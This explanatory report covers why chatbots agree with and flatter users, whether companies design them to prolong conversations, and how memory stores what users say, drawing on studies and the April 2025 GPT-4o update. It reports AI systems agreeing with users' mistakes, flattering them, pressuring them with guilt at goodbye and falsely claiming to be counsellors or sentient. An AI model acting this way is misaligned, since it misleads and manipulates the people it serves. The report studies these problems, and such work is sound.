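The example assumes that there are only two possible answers, that the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly, and that training reaches the best possible solution. In practice, reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and training only approximates the solution, so 98% is not a forecast for a real product. The example also assumes that raters favour agreement on this question. If 60% of them preferred the answer that corrects the tenant, the same arithmetic would cut agreement from 50% to about 2%.

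Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a mistaken user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, and had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, and the corrections scored higher on the rest.

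They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept only the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers produced more agreement on questions where the scores favoured agreement, and less on the others. They also found that a model agreed with users' mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before. The evidence covers public reward models and factual questions, so a company's private reward model could score agreement differently.

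A strong dislike counts for more than a mild preference, so training can make a model agree less even if raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose raters compare five pairs of answers. In four pairs, 60% of them prefer the agreeing answer. In the fifth, the agreeing answer is dangerous and only 5% prefer it. In log-odds, the agreeing answer's score advantage is +0.41 in each of the first four pairs and −2.94 in the fifth, for an average of about −0.26. Light training on these scores would therefore make the model agree less, although agreement won four of the five comparisons.

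### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

The evidence on whether real raters favour agreement has become more mixed since the first studies. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, an early study led by the AI company Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers that crowdworkers had compared. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, then used a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

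Agreement can also be right. If a user says that the Earth orbits the Sun, a chatbot should agree, and a rater who prefers that answer isn't asking for flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer supported it. The study applied the grader to three sets of human preferences: Anthropic's crowdworker data, votes by users of the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which contains choices by people in five countries.

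| Preference data | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52.5% in the third. The 60% in the tenant example is therefore plausible, and a low penalty for drifting could turn even a 52.5% preference into agreement 73% of the time. But raters' preference for agreeable answers was often strongest where the user was right. Raters who reward agreement with true claims may still teach a model to agree in general.

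When users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost in Chatbot Arena, but 2.3 points less often than it lost in Community Alignment. Who did the rating may explain the difference. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, the bias should be worst where people rate answers to their own questions, as they do in Chatbot Arena. The results fit this explanation, but the datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not test it.

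People show a clearer preference for agreement when they talk about their own lives. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 American adults discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. The conversations were only three exchanges long.

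Developers train chatbots using rewards from human raters and from AI models that grade answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small model with criteria that either stressed or played down each value. Stressing the values raised unwarranted agreement by about three percentage points compared with playing them down. Stressing values chosen at random sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it. A company could therefore train a sycophantic chatbot without any human raters if it carelessly rewarded a value such as "supportiveness".

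Reddit users who blame RLHF are right that rewards can make a chatbot too agreeable. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), OpenAI partly blamed a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for the flattering GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. But these Reddit users' further claim that people generally reward flattery is too strong. Raters prefer agreement only slightly, and some groups of raters prefer disagreement when the user is wrong.

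### Is it the conversation, the company or the training?

To find out whether a chatbot is mirroring a user, a researcher has to ask it the same question with and without the user's opinion. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) bases its definition of sycophancy on this comparison. If the answer stays the same, any agreement with the user is coincidental, but if it changes, the stated opinion caused the change.

The user's opinion can reach the model through a typed message or a saved memory, and the system prompt may tell the model to adapt to whatever the user says. Training determines how the model responds to all of this text. The forum's theories are therefore less opposed than they sound, because a chatbot needs both the user's input and the right training to mirror the user.

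Older models were easy to sway within a conversation. Sharma and colleagues tested models from 2023. When they added a sentence such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure" to a question, where X was wrong, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Meta's Llama 2. When a user said only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

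Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested GPT-5.2 in March 2026 and got a very different result. They generated conversations in which a user defends a plausible misconception, then asked the model a question that someone with that misconception would get wrong. On science and medicine questions that GPT-5.2 had first answered correctly, it switched to the user's wrong answer 1.1% of the time after reading the conversation. It gave the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time when asked again without the conversation, so the user's opinion had no visible effect. On moral questions, the conversation raised the figure from 1.0% to 5.7%. The tests are too different to measure progress since 2023, but a single mistaken user no longer changes a leading model's answer to most factual questions.

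The system prompt can make the same model much more or less agreeable. One forum member pointed to what they described as an old system prompt for GPT-4o, which included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe". The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues provides better evidence, because its three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o. A system prompt was enough to produce the affirming chatbot. To make the neutral one, the researchers had to pass each reply through the model again to remove leftover validation, because training had already given GPT-4o a tendency to affirm people without being told to.

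Saved memory has the largest effects in these studies. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, recorded two weeks of real chatbot use by 38 American students. They asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the person asking was in the wrong in all ten. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's earlier chats, or with a short memory profile drawn from those chats.

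| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with earlier chats | Change with memory profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |

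For three of the models, a profile summarising the student had a much larger effect than the chats it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction had more effect than the facts about the student. They built the profiles themselves because companies do not reveal how their memory features work, so the figures may not hold for ChatGPT or Gemini as people use them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised unwarranted agreement by about seven percentage points.

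The effect of memory also depends on what the software saves. Bensal and colleagues tested three commercial memory systems, which save short notes from a conversation and add them to later conversations. When the notes replaced the full conversation, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on 18% to 41% of the moral questions, up from 5.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2% with one of the systems. The rise was much smaller on science questions, where GPT-5.2 switched on 2.6% to 3.7%.

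The notes tend to keep what the user said and drop the chatbot's reply. Suppose a user argues that it is fine to read a partner's messages, and the chatbot explains why it is not. The software may save only that the user thinks it is fine. In a later chat, the model is given this note as a fact about the user, with no record of the objection. When the simulated users admitted their mistake before the conversation ended, switching with the worst system fell from 42% to 7%. Making that system save the chatbot's side too halved the problem, and replacing its notes with a summary of the whole conversation cut switching from 41% to 13%.

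The researchers used moral dilemmas on which crowdworkers had broadly agreed, to address the objection that a chatbot ought to respect a user's values on moral questions. The model switched 12.6% of its answers to these questions when they gave it the conversation with a minimal prompt, and 21.4% when they presented the same conversation as saved memories. So labeling text as "memory" makes a model more likely to follow the user, even when the text is unchanged.

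Training matters too. Jain's five models received identical descriptions of the ten conflicts, but with no context, the share of sycophantic answers ranged from 30% to 73%. Nothing about the user can explain this difference. Differences in training are the likely cause, though the comparison can't show which stage was responsible. The more specific before-and-after comparison by Shapira and colleagues suggests that it was reinforcement learning.

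### How far the mirror theory works

The mirror theory predicts that rewording a question will change the answer. One forum member advised others to ask about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas rather than whether bananas had made them ill, because the second question would produce a list of reasons to fear bananas. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that human flatterers look for openings to praise someone, while a chatbot mostly goes along with an opinion or feeling once the user has revealed it. The paper compares this to a private mirror because nobody else is usually present to object.

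Experiments support this for evaluations and framing. Sharma and colleagues asked models to comment on poems, arguments and maths solutions. Comments on the same work were warmer if the user claimed to like it and harsher if the user claimed to dislike it. Jain and colleagues asked two models to explain a possible government policy on each of ten political topics, with and without access to a student's earlier chats. The students then rated how closely each explanation matched their politics. On average, the chats made no significant difference. But when a model could guess a student's politics very accurately, its explanations were a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views, on a four-point scale, than when it could not guess them.

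That shift is modest, and mirroring could produce it only when there was something to mirror. There is less evidence about tone of voice. Many users report that ChatGPT copies how they speak, and the instruction to match the user's vibe would explain this, but Jain and colleagues did not measure style or tone.

Chatbots give different people different answers to the same question. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini paste identical questions into their own accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 35% of answers from these accounts, compared with 93% when the researchers queried them without any user history. This shows that the account affects the answer, but not that the models mirror users' preferences, because the researchers did not test whether the people who got Tesla were the ones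 who liked it.

The theory fails most clearly when a chatbot disagrees. GPT-5.2 read whole conversations in which a user argued for a scientific error, and it almost never adopted the error. In Jain's study, with no context, Gemini 2.5 Pro at least hinted that the user was to blame in 70% of the conflicts, and even GPT 4.1 Mini did so in 27%, although each description gave the user's side. The theory also doesn't explain trained refusals, such as DeepSeek-R1's, because the user's opinion doesn't cause them. OpenAI also states in its published rules that a model should not change its stance solely to agree with someone. This doesn't prove that its models behave that way, but it shows that the company is not trying to build a model that simply agrees with its users.

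Chatbots also flatter people who have given them nothing to reflect. The forum member who asked ChatGPT a plain technical question expressed no opinion of themselves, but ChatGPT said it was the kind of question that separates knowing a tool from truly understanding it. Irrelevant text can also affect how sycophantic chatbots are. When Jain and colleagues put unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks before the personal conflicts, sycophantic answers rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that unwarranted agreement also rose after a conversation with a different person, which mirroring would not explain, and fell slightly after long analytical text.

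The mirror theory is even weaker as an explanation of who is responsible. It implies that neutral questions will get neutral answers, but the moral questions in the memory experiment were neutral. The user's opinion came from an earlier conversation, through a note that the software had saved and that the user might not have known about.

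## Are chatbots built to keep people talking?

Some people believe that companies build chatbots to hold users' attention for as long as possible. The Reddit users who thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose held a version of this belief. A respondent quoted in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) probably did too. The respondent wrote that AI doesn't care about them but is good at making them feel that it does, and added, "That's what it is paid to do."

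People probably base this belief on social media feeds. A company that sells advertising in a feed can show more of it to people who scroll for longer, so it has reason to rank posts by how well they hold attention, judge changes by their effect on use, and add features such as endless scrolling. Someone who has seen this on Facebook could reasonably expect it of ChatGPT. OpenAI also hired thousands of people after ChatGPT's success, many of them from technology giants whose products compete for screen time, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

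The belief that chatbots are built to keep people talking combines four claims: that developers reward a model for engagement during training, that they use engagement to choose which version to release, that they add features that prolong use, and that the company earns more when people use the product more. All four tend to be true of feeds funded by advertising, but any one of them can be true of a chatbot without the others. For example, a company might never reward long conversations in training but still release whichever version brought the most people back.

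### How many people believe it?

No representative survey appears to have asked people whether companies design chatbots to prolong conversations. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports the closest question, from a May 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults who had used a chatbot in the past six months for a social or emotional purpose, even if only to amuse themselves. Asked which of seven things AI had ever seemed to do, 27% ticked "want to keep you talking with it" (31% of people under 45 and 21% of older people). More respondents, 35%, ticked "agree with you too much".

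The question was about what the chatbot seems to want, so both someone who suspects a business motive and someone who thinks the chatbot enjoys their company could tick the box. The survey also left out people who use chatbots only for work or research.

Other polls show a more general distrust. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a separate survey from that month, in which 22% of American chatbot users said they had felt manipulated. In a June 2026 CNN poll reported by Good Morning America, 69% of Americans trusted AI companies "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users. People can distrust these companies over privacy or jobs, so neither figure measures how many believe chatbots are built to keep them talking.

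### What people notice in a manipulative reply

Interviews better show how the belief works in practice. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people eleven short conversations, each with two possible chatbot replies to the same request, one with a manipulative tactic and one without. The researchers based the conversations on real cases, found by sorting 482 incidents from two public databases. They didn't tell participants that one reply in each pair was manipulative, but asked each time whether either felt manipulative or deceptive. The table shows the tactics participants noticed most and least often.

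| What the manipulative reply did | Participants who noticed, out of 34 |
| --- | --- |
| Turned sexual in a role-play with a 14-year-old | 31 |
| Recommended particular products without being asked | 31 |
| Claimed to be a licensed counsellor | 29 |
| Gave a needlessly long answer to a simple coding question | 19 |
| Flattered the user about their intelligence | 17 |
| Summarised a paywalled article without disclosing its sources | 15 |

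Of these tactics, a company could most easily use long answers and flattery to prolong ordinary conversations, and roughly half the participants missed each one. Some took length for thoroughness and praise for politeness. People who cared mainly about finishing the task often paid no attention to the chatbot's phrasing. One participant called it "heart-warming" when a chatbot congratulated a user on stopping their medication.

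Those who did notice often said the reply got in their way. One said the long coding answer was "just wasting my time". Another explained a reply that agreed with everything as "echoing your view so you stay engaged", which is the attention theory. But noticing a tactic did not always put people off. Of the 25 participants who recognised the flattery, 8 still preferred the flattering reply, whereas only 1 of 31 preferred the reply with the product recommendations.

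The paper gives two overall recognition rates that do not match. It reports that participants recognised 310 of the 374 manipulative replies (83%), but also that each participant recognised an average of 7.5 out of 11 (68%). The higher figure may include people who agreed only after the interviewer had explained the tactic. Even the lower figure probably overstates how much people notice in daily life, because few users ask themselves after every reply whether it was manipulative.

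Participants disagreed about who was responsible. When a chatbot falsely claimed to be a counsellor, 22 named the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When a reply contained what looked like invented academic references, 13 named the model and 11 the company. The false claim may look more like somebody's decision, and the false references more like a malfunction. Six people held the user responsible for falling for flattery.

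The participants were all between 18 and 29, and many studied computing or design, so the numbers don't represent the public. The study also doesn't show why chatbots behave this way. Shi and colleagues defined the tactics by their effect on users and took no position on whether a company intended them. Under this definition, a rambling answer counts as manipulative even if nobody at the company wanted the conversation to last longer.

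### Do developers reward engagement in training?

At least one company, Chai Research, has rewarded engagement directly and published the results. Its app lets people chat with invented characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes how the company's researchers trained a reward model on signs in their logs that a user had stayed interested, such as continuing the conversation. The chatbot then drafted several replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest score. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised the share of users who kept returning by more than 30%.

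Chai's researchers trained only the model that scored the chatbot's drafts, not the chatbot itself. But a user would not see the difference, and a company could use the same scores to fine-tune the chatbot. The experiment shows that the method works without human raters, because the labels come from the logs.

OpenAI has published nothing similar about ChatGPT. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it rates answers in reinforcement learning on several signals, including whether they are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules, and whether users like them. It does not list time spent or messages sent, but it also doesn't give the full set of signals or their weights, so outsiders can't check whether it uses either measure.

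Training comes closest to rewarding engagement when it rewards answers that users like. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, while engagement measures what the person does afterwards. A tenant might give a thumbs-up to a clear answer about a deposit and then not open the app for a month. But people may also return to a chatbot because they like its answers, so training for approval could raise engagement even if no one intended it. That seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025.

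### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model for most ChatGPT users, and OpenAI had been updating it every few months. For the April update, the company combined several changes that had each looked good alone, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI later said that together the changes had probably weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

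A modest change in weighting can do this. The tenant who painted the bedroom black wants to hear that the landlord can't charge for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the answer correcting the tenant scores 1 point higher on the original signals, while the agreeing answer scores 2 points higher on the thumbs data. If the thumbs data make up 20% of the total reward, the correcting answer scores higher overall by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If they make up 40%, the agreeing answer scores higher by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points, so training now pushes the model towards agreeing, even though the raters' opinions haven't changed.

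OpenAI then ran its standard evaluations on the new model. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests, in which the company gives a small share of users the new version and compares them with everyone else. OpenAI says these tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and "usage patterns". The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

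Hill and Valentino-DeVries add details that OpenAI's account leaves out. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and some anonymously. Four unnamed employees said the winning version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. If they are right, a measure of engagement counted in HH's favour.

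OpenAI says that several of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that they were more concerned about its tone and did not name sycophancy as the problem. The Times cites an unnamed member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, who said the team found HH too eager to continue the conversation and to praise the user. Three employees, also unnamed, said the team had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss the model's sycophancy. The two accounts conflict on whether anyone identified the problem before the launch, and no public document resolves the conflict.

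They agree on what happened next. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update on 24 and 25 April. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one of them jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT said the idea had potential. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

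The restored version had a milder form of the same problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote publicly that the last couple of updates, including that one, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. The Times reports that OpenAI wanted to keep that version's improvements in maths, science and coding. In August the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model, which was less likely to validate its users.

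The episode is evidence that OpenAI rewarded approval in training and got a model that flattered people, but it doesn't show that training rewarded engagement itself. The evidence that OpenAI chose between versions by engagement is stronger. The company confirms that it looks at usage patterns before a release and that it let positive signals from users outweigh its testers' unease. The unnamed employees are the only source for how much return visits counted compared with ratings. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests look good.

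### How choosing between versions adds up

A company can make its chatbot more engaging without ever rewarding return visits in training, by choosing the version that brings the most people back. Suppose it builds five versions of an update, and their next-day return rates differ more or less by accident, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. On average, the best of the five will beat the typical version by about 1.2 points. If the company picks the best one each time and builds the next update on it, five updates will raise the return rate by almost six points.

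This example is simplified, since real companies also choose on accuracy, safety and cost, and their tests are noisy. But it shows why a company can truthfully say it doesn't train for engagement while its users find the product increasingly hard to stop using. Whatever makes people return, whether better answers or more flattery, will increase along with the return rate.

### Time spent and return visits

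OpenAI gave its fullest public answer to the attention theory in August 2025, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. The company says its goal is not to hold people's attention. It says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

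These statements are compatible. A tenant who gets a good answer in two minutes and comes back the next day about a broken boiler spends little time in the product but returns often. But by most definitions return visits are a form of engagement, so people who say that OpenAI tracks engagement are right. The number of returns also doesn't measure why people came back. HH's testers reportedly returned more often, but OpenAI withdrew HH within days.

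Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times how this began. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track, among other things, how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley said this was controversial at the time because colleagues who were used to judging their work by its research value asked why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT.

The most direct evidence of a target is less firmly sourced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff, writing that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. Their sources were four unnamed employees with access to the company's messaging system. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

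A target for daily users is different from a target for minutes of use. If 100 million people have accounts and 30% of them visit on a given day, the product has 30 million daily users. To raise that by 5%, to 31.5 million, the company could attract 5 million new people who visit as often as the existing users, or persuade existing users to visit on more days. The first is ordinary growth and the second is closer to what people fear, but neither requires longer conversations.

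### Goodbyes on companion apps

The claim about features is easiest to support for companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) collected 1,200 replies that six popular apps gave when users said goodbye. Roughly two in five replies used emotional pressure, such as telling the user "I exist solely for you", making them feel guilty for leaving, hinting at something they would miss, or acting as though the user could not leave.

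The researchers then tested the same tactics in a controlled chat. Compared with a neutral reply, a manipulative one increased how much people did after saying goodbye, such as writing further messages, by as much as 14 times. The team also tested why people stayed. Enjoyment, which would have made "manipulation" a harsh word for the tactics, did not explain the effect. Curiosity and anger did, with some people staying to find out what the chatbot had hinted at and others staying to object.

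A person who writes three more messages to complain is engaged only in the narrowest sense. In a further experiment, the tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a company that used them might extend conversations by a few minutes but lose customers.

The study shows that the replies prolong use, but it can't show that anyone designed them to. A model that has learned from romantic fiction and private arguments could respond clingily to a goodbye without being told to, especially if its system prompt describes a devoted partner. One of the six apps, a wellness app called Flourish, never used the tactics, so companies can avoid such replies. Those that keep them after complaints are choosing to, whatever the original cause.

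A related pattern appears in conversation logs from outside the laboratory. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chats of very heavy chatbot users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. The researchers labelled messages by content and used regression to predict how many more would follow in the conversation, allowing for how far it had already gone. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. They also went on longer after the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities or sentience, or told the user that something had grand significance.

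These are correlations. Romantic talk may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to turn romantic. Still, the pattern suggests that a company that selects for long conversations, as Chai did, risks also selecting for false claims of sentience.

### Features of general-purpose chatbots

The evidence on whether products such as ChatGPT are built to keep people talking is mixed. Many replies end with an offer to do something more, which users will find useful if they wanted the extra help and will see as a trick to continue the conversation if they didn't. Shi and colleagues class excessive follow-up questions as manipulative padding. Whether a particular offer fits that description depends on how often people accept it and are glad they did, and companies have the data to find out.

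Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. To the researchers' surprise, voice mode made no difference to people's emotional wellbeing. It seems like a feature that would hook people, since the advanced version of 2024 sighed and paused for breath, and some outside testers told it they would miss it. The people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not establish that heavy use harmed them, since lonely or unhappy people may use chatbots more.

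Some features discourage prolonged use. In August 2025 OpenAI began asking users during long sessions whether it was a good time for a break. The user can press "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful". The company has not said how many people stop chatting after seeing this reminder.

The replacement of GPT-4o is a better test, because it put engagement at risk. OpenAI cited safety when it made the chatbot cooler. GPT-5 validated users less, and some complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. A company that cared only about engagement would have been unlikely to release it. But after users objected, OpenAI restored some of the warmth. By October, according to the Times, Altman had said that ChatGPT could be friendlier again, and users could choose personalities such as "quirky" or "friendly". OpenAI also planned to allow erotic conversations for adults.

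### Who gains from a longer conversation?

The comparison with social media is weakest on money. Showing someone another post costs a platform very little, but every chatbot reply requires new computation. Suppose, for illustration, that a reply costs the company one cent and a subscriber pays $20 a month. A subscriber who gets 300 replies costs $3, which leaves $17 for everything else. One who gets 3,000 costs $30, so the company loses $10. The company wants both to renew, but it would be better off if the second one talked less.

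In January 2025 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was losing money on ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month plan, because subscribers used it more than expected. Companies also limit how many messages people can send, even on paid plans, which suggests that not every extra message earns them money.

A subscription still gives the company a reason to make people attached to the product, since they are more likely to keep paying for something they use every day. OpenAI makes a similar point when it says that if ChatGPT helps people, they will want it to do more and "decide to subscribe for the long haul". Companion apps can charge for attachment more directly. Replika, an early companion app built partly on OpenAI's technology, began charging users to exchange erotic messages with their companions, and some protested that they needed the companions to cope with depression and anxiety.

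Investors give companies another reason to want more use, even when that use loses money. At the time of the Times investigation, OpenAI was valued at $500 billion, had 800 million weekly users and needed billions of dollars for chips, data centres and staff. It could justify its valuation partly by showing that more people used ChatGPT and paid for it. This pressure favours more users and more frequent visits, but not necessarily longer conversations.

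Advertising makes the chatbot business more like that of a social media feed. If each reply still costs one cent but an advertisement beside it earns 1.5 cents, a user who gets 3,000 replies is worth ten times as much as one who gets 300. Shi and colleagues note that some conversational search products have tested "sponsored follow-up questions". A company that sells these earns money when the user asks another question.

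In January 2026 OpenAI announced it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid one. It said advertisers would not influence the answers and that it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The following month Anthropic said it would keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertising, partly because advertisements would give it an incentive to maximise how long people used Claude and how often they returned. The argument about incentives is sound, though Anthropic was also promoting itself against a rival. A promise not to optimise for time spent matters more once time spent brings in money, and outsiders cannot check whether the promise is kept.

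The belief that companies profit from every extra minute of use was mostly wrong for subscription chatbots in 2025, but it has become more accurate for chatbots that carry advertising. People who formed it by analogy with Facebook may eventually prove right.

Lawsuits may eventually provide better evidence of motive. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. One came from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They accuse the company of designing GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence. A complaint contains only one side's allegations, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages and test results. These could show whether OpenAI knew that a version of ChatGPT prolonged conversations and released it for that reason.

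Lawsuits also weaken the incentive to keep people talking. After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. The longest conversations may therefore be the most dangerous for users and cost the company the most in computing and legal expenses.

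## Do chatbots remember their users and learn from their chats?

People who use the same chatbot can hold opposite beliefs about what it remembers. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese chatbot users aged 19 to 27, with ChatGPT's memory as the main example. Some thought memory ended with the conversation, and one said it could "only be maintained in the same dialogue window". Others thought the company used their chats for further training, and one worried that it had done so "from the very beginning". People with some technical experience often pictured memory as selective. One, who worked in software engineering, thought the system extracted important points and stored them separately. Many participants said they did not know how memory worked, including an AI researcher who had never used the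 feature.

The paper gives no counts for these beliefs, and the participants were young and mostly university-educated, so the interviews don't show how common each belief is. Several participants also used Chinese chatbots such as Kimi and Doubao, so they may have formed a belief that was wrong about ChatGPT by using another chatbot that did work that way.

Each of these ideas fits a real part of the system, though Zhang and colleagues describe many of them as inaccurate because people took one part for the whole. The ideas match the three places where Lin says a chatbot can hold information. Someone who thinks memory ends with the conversation is describing the context. One participant called memory "the stacking of text content", which is a good description of how a context grows. The software engineer was describing saved memory, and the people who worried about training were describing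 how a company can later change the weights.

### Leaving the company out

Where people think their words go also depends on whether they picture a company being involved. For *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 Americans aged 18 to 62 to start booking a New York hotel with two chatbots, then draw where their information had gone. Google's Gemini used Google's own hotel service, while ChatGPT used an add-on from the travel company Expedia.

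The 21 participants drew Gemini in four ways. Four drew a chatbot that handled the booking itself and passed their details to Google. Four saw it as an interface for dealing with Google, and four thought Gemini and Google were the same thing. The other nine drew information going from the chatbot to the hotel service, without Google. For ChatGPT, all 21 drew information going straight from the chatbot to the add-on, without OpenAI.

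Participants trusted the ChatGPT arrangement more, even though it involved two companies and Gemini's involved only one. Their opinions of Google seem to explain part of this. One participant refused to give Gemini payment details because of Google's privacy record. Another said that "if you're sharing with Gemini, you're sharing with Google", and assumed that Google used the data to sell her things. She was right about the sharing, but Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (October 2026) states that the company does not currently use Gemini chats to show people advertisements.

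The study may exaggerate how much people overlook OpenAI. Google's name appeared on its hotel service, while OpenAI was less well known than ChatGPT, so some participants may have used "ChatGPT" to mean the company as well. Participants also entered made-up personal details into a laboratory account, and ChatGPT could not complete a hotel booking at the time. Still, people who think only of a chatbot and an add-on have little reason to ask how long a company keeps their conversations.

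### The path of one private sentence

Suppose the tenant types, "I've been off work with depression since March, so I'm behind on the rent." The sentence first enters the context, so the mention of depression can affect every later reply in that chat. A new chat starts with a new context, without the old conversation.

The chatbot may also send parts of the sentence to other services at this stage. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use personal details to word a web search, and Google says that Gemini shares necessary information with other services when it carries out a task. If the chatbot searched for help with rent during a depressive illness, the search provider would receive part of the tenant's message. Google warns that deleting a Gemini chat does not delete what other apps have already received.

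The product may then save a note, such as "The user is off work with depression." Claude's memory is on by default for personal accounts, but it does not save health information unless the user turns on a setting for sensitive topics, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Claude never saves some details, such as criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks. Google says that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats when memory is on. OpenAI says it has trained ChatGPT not to save health details unless the user asks, but audits have found many such details in users' saved memories.

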